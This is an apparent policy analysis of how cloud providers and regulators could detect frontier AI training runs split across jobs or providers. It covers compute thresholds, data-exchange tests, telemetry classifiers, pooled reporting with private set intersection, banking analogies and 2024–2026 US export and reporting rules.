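The jobs exchange updates every 500 steps, so each site sends about 1.4 petabytes in 100 days, twice D. The second algorithm therefore adds up the four jobs' compute, reaches 10^26 FLOP and marks the customer for inspection.

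The result also depends on how a provider counts compute. The first algorithm uses each job's theoretical compute. If the provider multiplies the chips' peak speed by the job's running time, each share counts as about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and two shares are enough to pass 10^26 FLOP.

But the algorithm did not need to combine the jobs, because each one exceeds R by itself. If four unrelated companies each held one job, the procedure would mark all four for inspection without connecting them. It would also mark a developer using 7,200 chips to train a complete, separate model. In this example the procedure detects a large customer, and the inspector must still find out whether the jobs are linked.

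The same is true of sequential splits generally. R is C divided by 3.5 years, so jobs that together reach C in less than 3.5 years must have an average speed above R, and at least one of them must exceed R by itself. Seferis and Fist are therefore right that splitting a run in sequence makes no difference to their procedure. But the procedure works by flagging every fast job, without linking jobs that continue one another.

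The exchange test matters more when each parallel job is slower than R. The run in the illustration would need at least 32 such jobs, so a developer could not keep every job slower than R simply by using two or three providers.

### How many customers would need inspection

Seferis and Fist expect unnecessary inspections to be affordable because few companies can pay for frontier training. But many more companies can afford 900 H100s, which are only about a thirtieth of the cluster in the illustration.

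No public source appears to count the customers above this level. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of them. If each customer used just enough to reach R, about 17,500 customers could do so at once. The true number must be far lower, because some companies use hundreds of thousands of chips and many run their own.

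Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a database that Epoch has since stopped updating, provides another rough guide. It lists more than 500 clusters and covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* sets a minimum size of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, close to R. Some older clusters are smaller, and one cluster can serve many customers. Still, the figures suggest there are likely hundreds of customers above R, and plausibly thousands.

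The number depends heavily on how much time a regulator allows for an undetected run:

| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at speed R | R in H100s at peak speed | Most customers at R that could run at once | Does one 7,200-chip share exceed R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about 11,700 | about 1,400 | No |
| 18 months | about 2,100 | about 7,500 | Yes |
| 3.5 years | about 900 | about 17,500 | Yes |

Choosing 18 months would more than halve the theoretical maximum and still catch each share in the illustration. At 100 days, the provider would have to link the shares to detect the run.

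The published version also has no minimum duration. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one hour exceeds R, although the chips could perform less than 1/28,000 of 10^26 FLOP in that time. More customers could therefore be marked over a year than are above R at any one moment. A provider could avoid most alarms from short rentals by averaging speed over several weeks.

There seems to be no published estimate of what an inspection would cost. Epoch's figures for OpenAI's spending and computing power in 2025 imply about $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, so a customer at R pays roughly $14 million a year. If an inspection takes two specialists two weeks and costs $20,000, inspecting 1,000 customers once a year would cost $20 million and occupy nearly 90 full-time specialists. That cost is small compared with the customers' bills, but finding the specialists could be difficult. Customers may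 also resist, because checking whether two jobs trained the same model may require access to code or checkpoints that the provider is not allowed to open.

The workload would grow over time. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, and they recommend adjusting the thresholds to keep up. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If both trends continued and regulators lowered C and R by a factor of three every year, the theoretical maximum number of customers at R would rise ninefold a year.

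The largest developers would always be above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly 1,900 times R. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so using several providers is normal for a large customer. A regulator would learn nothing new from a "to-be-inspected" label on such a company, and the procedure does not rank customers by how suspicious they are.

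### Checking every combination of jobs

The second algorithm examines every subset of a customer's jobs. A set of *n* jobs has 2^*n* − 1 non-empty subsets, which is about a million for 20 jobs and about a trillion for 40. No computer could check every subset of 100 jobs.

A provider can get nearly the same result with much less work. Adding a job never reduces a group's total compute, so for C the provider only needs to test the largest possible group. For jobs in sequence, it can use a standard scheduling method to find the set of non-overlapping jobs with the most compute. For R, it can check each sequential job separately.

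For parallel jobs, the software can link any two that exchanged more than D and treat each connected group as one possible run. It then adds up the group's compute and recalculates its combined speed only when a job starts or stops. The work grows roughly with the number of pairs of jobs, so even thousands of jobs are manageable. But one false link can join two large groups, as can also happen when a provider groups accounts.

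### One known customer and a few known providers

The procedure starts with a customer's identity and collects that customer's jobs. If Cedar and Dogwood, the two companies in the ownership example, appear as separate customers, the second algorithm runs once for each and never compares the two. It also misses a model that several universities train together, even if their jobs exchange a lot of data.

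A provider could instead group jobs by data exchange first and then identify their owners. This would find runs with several owners, but it would also group more unrelated jobs together, because companies exchange large amounts of data with suppliers and business partners.

When a company's ownership is uncertain, a provider can calculate the total compute with and without that company, and investigate ownership only if the two totals fall on different sides of a threshold. If Cedar and Dogwood each trained one share, both totals lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so ownership would not change the result for either threshold.

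The assumption that fewer than ten providers are capable is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. If the same share applied to the chips in operation, the remaining 29% would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 160 clusters as powerful as the one in the illustration. Many smaller owners, however, have far fewer than 29,000 chips in one place.

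A provider hosting only one share of a split training job needs 7,200 chips, far fewer than the whole job would need. State of AI's *Compute Index*, which an investor runs, lists 24,000 H100s at the cloud company Voltage Park, 23,536 comparable chips in the German supercomputer JUPITER and 10,752 in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. All three have enough for one share, though public supercomputers would not normally rent all their chips to one customer. Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers does not matter much, but every provider that does not report can hide a share of the total.

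Heim and colleagues make a related argument about how hard evasion would be. They expect each new generation of frontier models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train existing models, a developer would have to split the next generation's training run among more than ten providers to keep each part below it. This holds for a run far above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it could be split between just two providers.

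### Training with very little communication

Seferis and Fist said their procedure detects parallel splits unless the jobs can train almost independently. They gave three reasons why the early DiLoCo experiments did not defeat it. Cutting traffic a thousandfold would still leave a lot of it at frontier scale, the jobs would exchange data at regular intervals, and nobody had shown that the methods worked for frontier models.

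Covenant-72B has since cut the data each participant sent by much more than a thousandfold, though not at frontier scale. The second reason was never part of the procedure, because the second algorithm measures only data volume and does not check for regular intervals.

Choosing D involves a direct trade-off. The table compares two split runs and a daily checkpoint backup, using the amounts calculated earlier for 100 days:

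| Reduction from full exchange | D | Updates every 500 steps (1,400 TB) | Compressed updates (315 TB) | Daily backup between two unrelated training jobs (560 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6,900 TB | Missed | Missed | Ignored |
| 1,000 times | 690 TB | Linked | Missed | Ignored |
| 10,000 times | 69 TB | Linked | Linked | Linked, wrongly |

No value of D links both split runs without also linking the backup, so a provider would also have to compare the traffic with the jobs' activity. D is also a total, so two jobs that exchange a little data every day will reach it if they run long enough. A weekly limit would avoid this.

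Seferis and Fist say detection fails when the jobs in a training run exchange almost no data. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialized parts and uses only some of them for each token. Researchers have trained such parts separately and combined them afterwards, but only at a small scale. Seferis and Fist add that detection would be even harder if a developer could split a run into 100 small jobs instead of ten larger ones.

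Their main remedy is for government institutes to follow research on decentralized training and regularly advise policymakers, so that regulators can adjust the procedure. They also suggest that hardware attestation may become necessary. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of facts about a job, such as how much computing it did, without revealing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues say the basic technology already exists, but nobody has fully tested it for this purpose in commercial use.

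Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to be ineffective against a capable and determined developer. Ansari warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

### Recognizing disguised training

A provider could make far fewer inspections if it could reliably tell training from other work. Fixed thresholds for chip activity are not enough to do this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) measured how many operations chips performed per byte moved to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that were not training, 101 were within the range typical of training.

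Their study, from June 2026, therefore used patterns over time. Nvidia chips constantly report measurements such as power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. The researchers recorded nine of these measurements once per second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Of these runs, 867 trained AI models, 352 used finished models to answer requests, and 185 did other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised the activity in 421 of the training runs.

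The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. On runs left out of its training data, it was correct 98.2% of the time, detected 98.9% of the training windows, and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. It still detected most disguised training when that type of disguise was left out of its training data, but its accuracy varied widely.

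The false-alarm rate matters more in a real data center than in the study, where well over half of the runs were training. If one window in 20 came from training, about 37% of the alarms would be false. A chip that never trained a model would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A provider could require the pattern to persist for hours, which would remove false alarms caused by random errors but not those caused by unusual work that always resembles training.

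Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with at most eight Nvidia GPUs, so their results may not apply to clusters of thousands of chips. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with the measurements, which is reasonable when a provider monitors a customer, because the provider controls the machines, but less so when a regulator monitors a company that owns its chips.

External measurements can help in that case. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second power traces. A classifier separated training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Kimpson and colleagues studied a whole site, but only in simulations.

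Heim and colleagues had already warned that laboratory results may not carry over to commercial data centers, where software and hardware vary more. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. They proposed that providers collect examples from the clusters they rent out, ask customers to declare what they are running, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure.

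The first algorithm is hard to deceive because it flags almost every large job, whatever its pattern of activity. If a provider adds a classifier and clears the jobs it labels as inference, the provider will inspect fewer innocent customers, but a customer can then keep a training job out of the total by disguising it as inference. Some inference is also part of a training run, as in reinforcement learning across several sites, so a classifier could correctly label one site's activity and still cause the provider to miss its link to the rest of the run.

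### Balancing false links and missed links

A provider could combine several tests instead of relying on fixed totals. Suppose there are 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of the 499,500 possible pairs belong to common runs. The provider has three tests, with these invented error rates:

| Test | Finds among the 10 true pairs | Unrelated pairs that also pass |
|---|---|---|
| The jobs have the same owner | 7 | 1 in 1,000, or about 500 |
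| The jobs exchange a large amount of data | 8 | 1 in 10,000, or about 50 |
| The jobs stop and restart together | 6 | 1 in 1,000, or about 500 |

If the tests were independent, the provider could expect these results:

| Rule | True pairs found | True pairs missed | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 9.8 | 0.2 | about 1,050 |
| At least two tests | 7.9 | 2.1 | about 0.6 |
| All three tests | 3.4 | 6.6 | almost none |

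Requiring two tests is a worse compromise than it looks, because the tests are not independent. A company with two separate projects often copies data between them. If one in 20 of the 500 unrelated pairs with the same owner also exchanges a large amount of data, those pairs alone produce 25 false links, about three times the number of true pairs found.

The provider can correct for this by scoring data exchange differently for jobs with the same owner, as it would for accounts that share an office. It would need examples of ordinary companies running separate projects and examples of known split runs. Developers that openly train across several sites could supply the split-run examples, though their records might not resemble those of a developer trying to hide a split run.

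The right balance depends on what happens after a match. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a provider would want fewer to avoid troubling legitimate customers. A provider could use the loose rule to decide whose records to examine, since this does not burden the customer, and require two tests before asking the customer for an explanation. Before reporting a customer to a regulator, the provider should have evidence that connects the particular jobs, such as a long series of matching exchanges, because common ownership and a large total would not be enough.

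## Why one provider cannot see the rest, and what shared reporting adds

All of these tests compare one job with another, so a provider can apply them only to jobs in its own data centers. If four competing companies each host one of the parallel shares in the illustration, each company has a single job and nothing to compare it with.

The job would also look ordinary. Suppose another customer trains a complete model of 200 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. By the parameter-based formula, this takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as one share. The providers would have nearly the same records of both jobs:

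| Record | One of the four shares | The complete smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | About 7,200 for 100 days | About 7,200 for 100 days |
| Compute | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Activity of the chips | Training | Training |
| Data sent to another site | 315 TB of compressed updates | 280 TB of backups |
| Customer | One company | One company |

The backup figure assumes the customer copies its 2.8 TB checkpoint to another site once a day. Updates differ from backups mainly in that they travel more often and in both directions.

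In a sequential split on large clusters, each provider would see about 29,000 chips running for 25 days. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal a customer who switches providers before the total reaches a threshold. But a customer who trains one smaller model quickly has the same rate.

### Clues at a single provider

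A provider can often tell that a customer regularly exchanges data with a competitor's data centers, because large cloud companies publish their internet address ranges. Heim and colleagues note that the timing and volume of such traffic can suggest that machines elsewhere took part in a training run. However, many companies keep databases or backups with a second provider, and the address doesn't show which of the competitor's customers received the data.

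If the copies synchronize at every step, a failure at another site can stop the provider's copy, so the provider may also notice stops with no matching failure in its own hardware logs. But software errors cause such stops too.

Public statements sometimes let a provider estimate how much of a model's training it didn't host. If a developer announces a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 42 trillion tokens, anyone can calculate that training took about 10^26 FLOP. A provider that supplied only a quarter of that would know that the rest ran elsewhere, if its job contributed to the model. But the job may have trained a different model, and the announcement usually comes after training has finished.

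A contract can require the customer to declare large training runs, including any part run at another provider. This gives an honest customer a clear duty and lets the provider end the contract if it later finds that a declaration was false. But the provider cannot check a customer's claim that nothing is running elsewhere.

### Adding up four reports

Providers could fill the gap by pooling their records, which the detection procedure of Seferis and Fist already assumes they can do. Suppose each of the four providers reports its customer's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a common body. The result depends on whether the reports identify the customer in the same way:

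| Identifiers in the four reports | Largest total under one identifier |
|---|---|
| All the same | 10^26 FLOP |
| Three the same, one different | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Two pairs | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All different | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the first case reaches 10^26 FLOP, so one missed link is enough to hide the total. Providers that pool their reports therefore need to identify customers reliably as well as report compute accurately.

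National tax numbers are a poor basis for linking a company's accounts across providers, because its subsidiaries in different countries have different numbers. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, would work better. Its public database lists each company's name and its direct and ultimate parents. But companies supply this information themselves, some give a reason for not naming a parent, and few rules outside finance require a company to have a code.

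Providers also have to report well below the legal threshold. If the rule required a report only at 10^26 FLOP, none of the four companies would send one. With a reporting level of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to split the job into more than 100 parts to keep each one below it. Ansari summarizes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data.

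The common body must also keep a running total that does not reset each year. In the slowest sequential split, the four jobs take 400 days, so a total that reset every 365 days would reach only about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. All the providers must also calculate compute the same way, because using peak speed instead of useful speed more than doubles the figure for each share.

Even a correct total of 10^26 FLOP under one identifier could come from four separate models. To check whether the jobs are linked, the body could ask the providers to compare traffic records. Each provider could look up which of its customers was using an address in the other's logs. Repeated matches would connect two jobs even if the customers had different names and owners. The comparison would fail if the updates passed through storage at a company outside the scheme.

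### Reports to a government body

In the simplest design, providers send a government body each large customer's name, ultimate parent, dates, number of chips and estimated compute. The body then adds up the reports and learns how much every large customer uses at every provider, while the providers learn nothing about one another's customers.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would work for a customer who breaks a rule at one provider, but it would not reveal the split run in the illustration, because none of the four providers has any reason to suspect its customer. Pooling reports can find such a run only if providers also report customers they do not suspect.

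A national body has trouble with customers and data centers abroad. Heim and colleagues propose that a US provider could report a foreign customer to the government of the allied country where it is based, and that the two governments could share some of the information. If the customer had subsidiaries in four countries, those governments would have to combine their records before anyone could see the total.

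Foreign customers may also fear that a government will use the reports for other purposes. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Compute totals reveal far less than the contents of an account, but a database of who is training large models, and when, would be valuable to intelligence agencies and attract hackers.

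### A clearing house run by the industry

Providers could instead send their reports to an organization they run together. Kelly and Saade describe such a consortium for catching hackers who rent US servers. They recommend that a non-profit trade association host it and that US cloud companies of all sizes join first, followed by reputable foreign providers and cybersecurity firms. Members would begin by sharing experience and warnings, and later connect their detection systems.

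Members need such a body because hackers already spread their work across several companies. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group said that "adversaries are resorting to a multi-cloud approach". The same person said they could see some malicious activity on another company's platform but could not act on it.

For training runs, the clearing house's staff would see the customer records, and members would receive only an alert when a total passed a threshold. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies permanent members, partly because the public might see the consortium as a surveillance program. They would still let the consortium pass credible reports of abuse to the authorities.

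Providers have less incentive to act against a large developer than against a hacker, however. A hacker's account is small and brings complaints, so a provider gains by closing it. A developer that rents 7,200 chips for 100 days is a valuable customer with no obvious victim, and it may prefer a provider that hasn't joined the clearing house. A voluntary clearing house also cannot compel the developer to explain what it trained.

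### Coded identifiers

Providers may not want to show their customer lists even to a clearing house. They could replace each name or tax number with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the original. The same input always produces the same hash, so the clearing house can add up the reports for each code. Nobody can calculate the input directly from the hash.

This gives little protection, because anyone can try every likely input. A US employer's tax number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. One modern graphics chip can calculate billions of hashes per second, so it could try them all in about a second. Company names are no safer, because official registers publish millions of them.

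Providers could add a secret value to each number before hashing it, which would stop outsiders from decoding the list. But every provider needs the secret to produce matching codes, so any of them could still decode the whole list. A separate company could keep the secret and produce the codes, but it would have to be trustworthy. The reported quantities can also reveal a customer, because a code with more than a million H100s could belong to very few companies.

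Hashing also limits matching to identical entries. Two spellings of one company's name produce different codes, so the providers have to clean their records in the same way before hashing them. The clearing house can't use the partial matches and scores that help a provider compare accounts inside its own database.

### Matching customers without showing the lists

Private set intersection is a better method, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. In a common version, each provider chooses a secret number, *a* for the first and *b* for the second. The software turns each identifier *x* into a number H(*x*), and the exchange has three steps:

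1. The first provider raises each H(*x*) to the power *a* and sends the results to the second, which raises them to the power *b*.
2. The second provider does the same with its own list, using *b*, and the first then applies *a*.
3. They compare the two lists. The same customer has the same value on both, because (H(*x*)^a)^b = (H(*x*)^b)^a.

The calculation uses arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover *a* or *b* from the results, so a provider can't test a billion tax numbers on its own computers, as it could with plain hashes. It could still add companies that aren't its customers to its list, to learn whether they rent from the competitor. The protocol doesn't check that the lists are accurate, so the providers would have to limit the lists' length or have someone audit them.

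A list of common customers doesn't give their total compute. For that, providers can use secret sharing, in which each splits its figure into random pieces and sends them to separate servers. With two servers and figures in units of 10^25 FLOP, one customer's reports might look like this:

| | True figure | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 2.5 | 7.1 | −4.6 |
| Provider 2 | 2.5 | −3.2 | 5.7 |
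| Provider 3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Provider 4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | −1.9 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

Neither server can work out any provider's figure from the pieces it receives, but the two servers' sums add up to the customer's total. A further calculation can reveal only whether that total reaches the threshold. In a real system, the pieces would be very large whole numbers, so that even their size revealed nothing. If the companies running the two servers secretly compared their pieces, they could reconstruct every provider's figure.

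Heim and colleagues call for an exchange that protects privacy in this way, but they leave its design to future work. The mathematics is well established, and there is little data to compare, since each provider has at most a few thousand large customers. But these methods only keep the identifiers private and don't make them better at showing that two customers are the same developer. If the developer rents through four companies with four tax numbers, the calculation finds no match because each provider's list has a different number.

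### Federated learning

Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning for their consortium. Each member trains a copy of the same detection model on its own records of abuse, then sends the changed parameters to a central server, which averages them and returns an improved model. Customer records stay with each provider. The chipmaker Nvidia offers software for this, which hospitals use to train models on medical scans.

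The parameters can still reveal something about the records used to train the model. Members can add random noise to the parameters before sending them, though too much noise makes the model less accurate, or encrypt them so that the server can average them without reading them. Kelly and Saade leave several other problems open. Providers store their records in different formats, and they would have to agree on how much weight each member's contribution gets. An attacker who controlled one member could also corrupt the shared model by training that member's copy on false examples.

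Federated learning has a more basic limitation for split training runs, because it doesn't combine the providers' records. Each provider gets a better detector but still applies it only to its own records, where one share of a split run looks almost the same as a complete training run for a smaller model. The providers would also have few confirmed split runs to learn from, though they have many examples of hackers' accounts. The method could help them recognize the traffic of a parallel split, but they would then have to share records to follow it up.

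### What banks have tried

Banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If it knows that several transactions on one business day were by or for the same person, it must add them up, even if they took place at different branches. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 20.8 million of them in fiscal year 2023. A cloud provider would be doing much the same if it added up one customer's usage across accounts and regions.

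A bank only has to add up the transactions in its own records. In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf wanted to pay $100,000 of his gambling debt to a Nevada casino without triggering a cash report. He bought cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000, so no bank had a transaction to report. Federal law makes it a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring, whether at one bank or several and even if the money is lawful. The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

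Making this a crime can deter people, but it doesn't help a bank see transactions at other banks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 therefore allows US banks to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary, and both banks must first notify FinCEN that they are taking part. The law protects them from being sued over what they share.

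In April 2024, Singapore's financial regulator launched COSMIC, a central platform on which six large banks share information about business customers. They may do so only if a customer's behavior shows enough warning signs of certain financial crimes. A bank can ask another for information, send information without a request, or place a customer on a shared watchlist. The more serious steps require stronger warning signs.

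Both systems depend on at least one bank suspecting something. That is often realistic for money laundering, where a shell company may receive large payments that don't fit its business. In the training example, every provider sees an ordinary developer using ordinary amounts of compute, so nobody would start an exchange. The cash reports are a better model for compute because they are routine, but the reporting level would have to be much lower than the legal threshold.

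In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, measured the benefit of pooling analysis. Its researchers created artificial payment data containing known money-laundering schemes. They compared banks that analyzed only their own payments with banks that combined their analysis nationally or across borders, using methods that protected customers' data. Joint analysis found up to three times as many complex schemes and produced up to 80% fewer false alarms.

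These are the best results, and they come from artificial data. The gain with real payments is unknown. Payments are also easier to link than computing jobs. A bank transfer identifies the accounts at both ends, so analysts can combine the records into a network and trace the money through it. A provider's records usually show only that data went to another company's address.

The cash reporting rule applies to a person's total for the day, so it is enough to show that the transactions belong to one person. With training, somebody must also show that the jobs built one model. However, because there are few large compute customers, a reporting body might receive only a few thousand reports a year, which people could read individually.

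### Sharing among AI developers

AI developers have begun to share information for their own protection. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats to advanced AI models and weaknesses in them. Anthropic's 2026 post on distillation attacks drew partly on other companies' observations of the same actors. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

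This shows that competitors can share evidence about accounts when the competitors are all potential victims. Those accounts had allegedly broken the companies' terms, and an indicator such as an IP address reveals little about legitimate customers. A scheme for finding split training runs, however, would need routine reports about customers who have done nothing wrong. The cloud companies would bear the burden, while regulators and the public would get most of the benefit.

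### Trade secrets and competition law

If competitors learn that a developer has used 29,000 chips for three months, they can estimate roughly how large its next model will be and when to expect it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing capacity and also develop AI models, so they could use such information against their own customers. An independent body can reduce this risk by withholding the records from the providers and telling them only what they need to act on.

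Competition authorities also worry when competitors exchange information about customers, prices or spare capacity, because doing so can help them avoid competing. Heim and colleagues list this among the problems that an exchange between providers must solve. Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law. None of these designs requires providers to share prices, and reports that go only to a government body raise less concern because the providers learn nothing about one another.

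The costs could affect competition. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties may keep small companies out of the market and give the largest providers more power. A low reporting threshold makes this worse because it covers providers that host only small shares of a training job.

### Privacy and constitutional limits

Most of these customers are companies, but their records contain personal data, such as directors' names and employees' IP addresses. European law generally requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of such data. Sending it to the United States is also difficult. Heim and colleagues point out that Europe's top court has twice struck down arrangements for doing so. A scheme that reports only a company's identifier and compute total would avoid much of this problem, but investigating a match might still require names and login records.

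In the United States, the Constitution also limits what the government can require. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, examines the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Courts have long held that people have little protection for business records they knowingly give to a company, and in 1979 the Supreme Court applied this to the phone numbers a person had dialed. Lu concludes that compute totals, usage logs and payment details probably fall into the same category.

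Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect privacy in the contents, and that forcing a provider to write decryption software would probably violate the First Amendment. The courts have not settled either question for cloud computing.

A duty to search can also bring a provider's searches under the Fourth Amendment. If a private company searches a customer's data mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. Lu considers it safer to require providers to report what they already know than to make them look for new information. Kelly and Saade give the same risk as a reason to keep agencies out of their consortium.

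Lu also distinguishes facts from opinions. Courts usually allow the government to require factual statements from businesses, but a duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes would face stricter review. By the same reasoning, a provider that had to certify that two jobs trained the same model would be giving an opinion, because it cannot read the data involved. A rule would be legally safer if providers reported only their totals and the receiving body decided which jobs belonged together.

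These arguments concern government demands. Providers could also change their contracts so that customers agree to the reports. But Lu notes that courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms removes a customer's Fourth Amendment rights, and that many give weight to how clearly the terms describe the sharing.

### Providers outside the scheme

If one of the four providers in the illustration doesn't take part, the reports add up to at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If two don't, the total falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The common body could investigate every customer who reaches half of the legal threshold, which would still catch the run with two reports missing. But it would also have to question more developers whose models really are below the threshold.

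Strict rules in one country may push customers towards providers in another. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They also discuss making access to advanced chips depend on joining it. This would give countries a strong reason to take part as long as the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips, but it could harm the US chip industry.

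Developers with their own data centers are another gap, because the customer and the provider are the same company. That company would have to report its own training runs, and no independent provider could contradict it. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. If the developer runs three of the four shares in its own data centers and rents capacity for the fourth, an outside provider can report only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

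## What the law asks operators to add up

As of December 2026, no country appears to require competing providers to pool records of their customers' training jobs. The US government came closest in January 2024, when it proposed that cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, but it never put the proposal into force. Since November 2026, US export rules have instead required a license when a data center abroad supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. In the European Union and California, developers must add up the compute used for their own models.

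| Rule | Who counts | What they count | Across which accounts or sites | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, January 2024 (not in force) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Compute used to train a foreign customer's model | Jobs the provider knows about, in a single data center | The Commerce Department |
| US chip-export rule, January 2026 | The company receiving the chips | No total; it screens remote users | Its own chips | The Commerce Department, as part of a license application |
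| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centers outside the US, with checks by their chip suppliers | Computing power available to covered companies | One data center, or several linked ones | The chip supplier, and the Commerce Department if a license is needed |
| EU AI Act | The developer | All compute used to train one model | All of them | The European Commission, above 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | All compute used to train one model | All of them | Nobody receives the total itself |

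### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The Commerce Department's proposal would have required US companies that rent out servers, storage and networks to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to collect addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report a transaction within 15 days of learning that it could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training.

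Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to make the same checks and send their reports to the US provider, which would have forwarded them to the department. This would have combined the reseller's customer records with the provider's records of the machines. A provider would have had to stop dealing with any reseller that did not comply.

The proposal would have done much less about split training runs. The Commerce Department had yet to settle which models counted as large, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained an interim definition. A model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met all of these conditions:

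- The machines were in a single data center.
- Connections of more than 100 Gbit/s joined them.
- Their combined peak speed was at least 10^20 operations per second.

Reaching that peak speed takes about 101,000 H100s. The run in the earlier illustration uses about 29,000, so it would have fallen outside the definition even if the developer had not split it. A run of any size spread over several data centers would also have fallen outside it. A provider hosting one of four shares would have had no reason to know about the other three.

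President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The customer checks also rested on an order he had signed in January 2021, so the department could have gone ahead with just those. It appears to have finalized neither requirement.

### Chips exported to China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it decides on licenses to export certain AI chips to China. One condition in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely. Unauthorized parties include those that US export rules already restrict because of who they are or what they do.

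The condition covers who uses the chips but doesn't limit how much computing one customer may do. A buyer that rented its chips to four permitted subsidiaries of one group could meet the condition without adding up their usage. The buyer also does the checks itself, in a country where US officials have little power to inspect its records.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The most demanding rule for operators is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on November 19, though the public can still comment on it. A company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to covered companies.

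A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries in Group D:5 of the US export rules, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, Russia and Iran. According to the National Law Review, the rule allows no license exceptions, and BIS will decide each license application case by case.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. It depends on how many multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition:

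TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the first two terms together give the chip's ordinary peak speed. For the H100, this is about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, are enough to exceed an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

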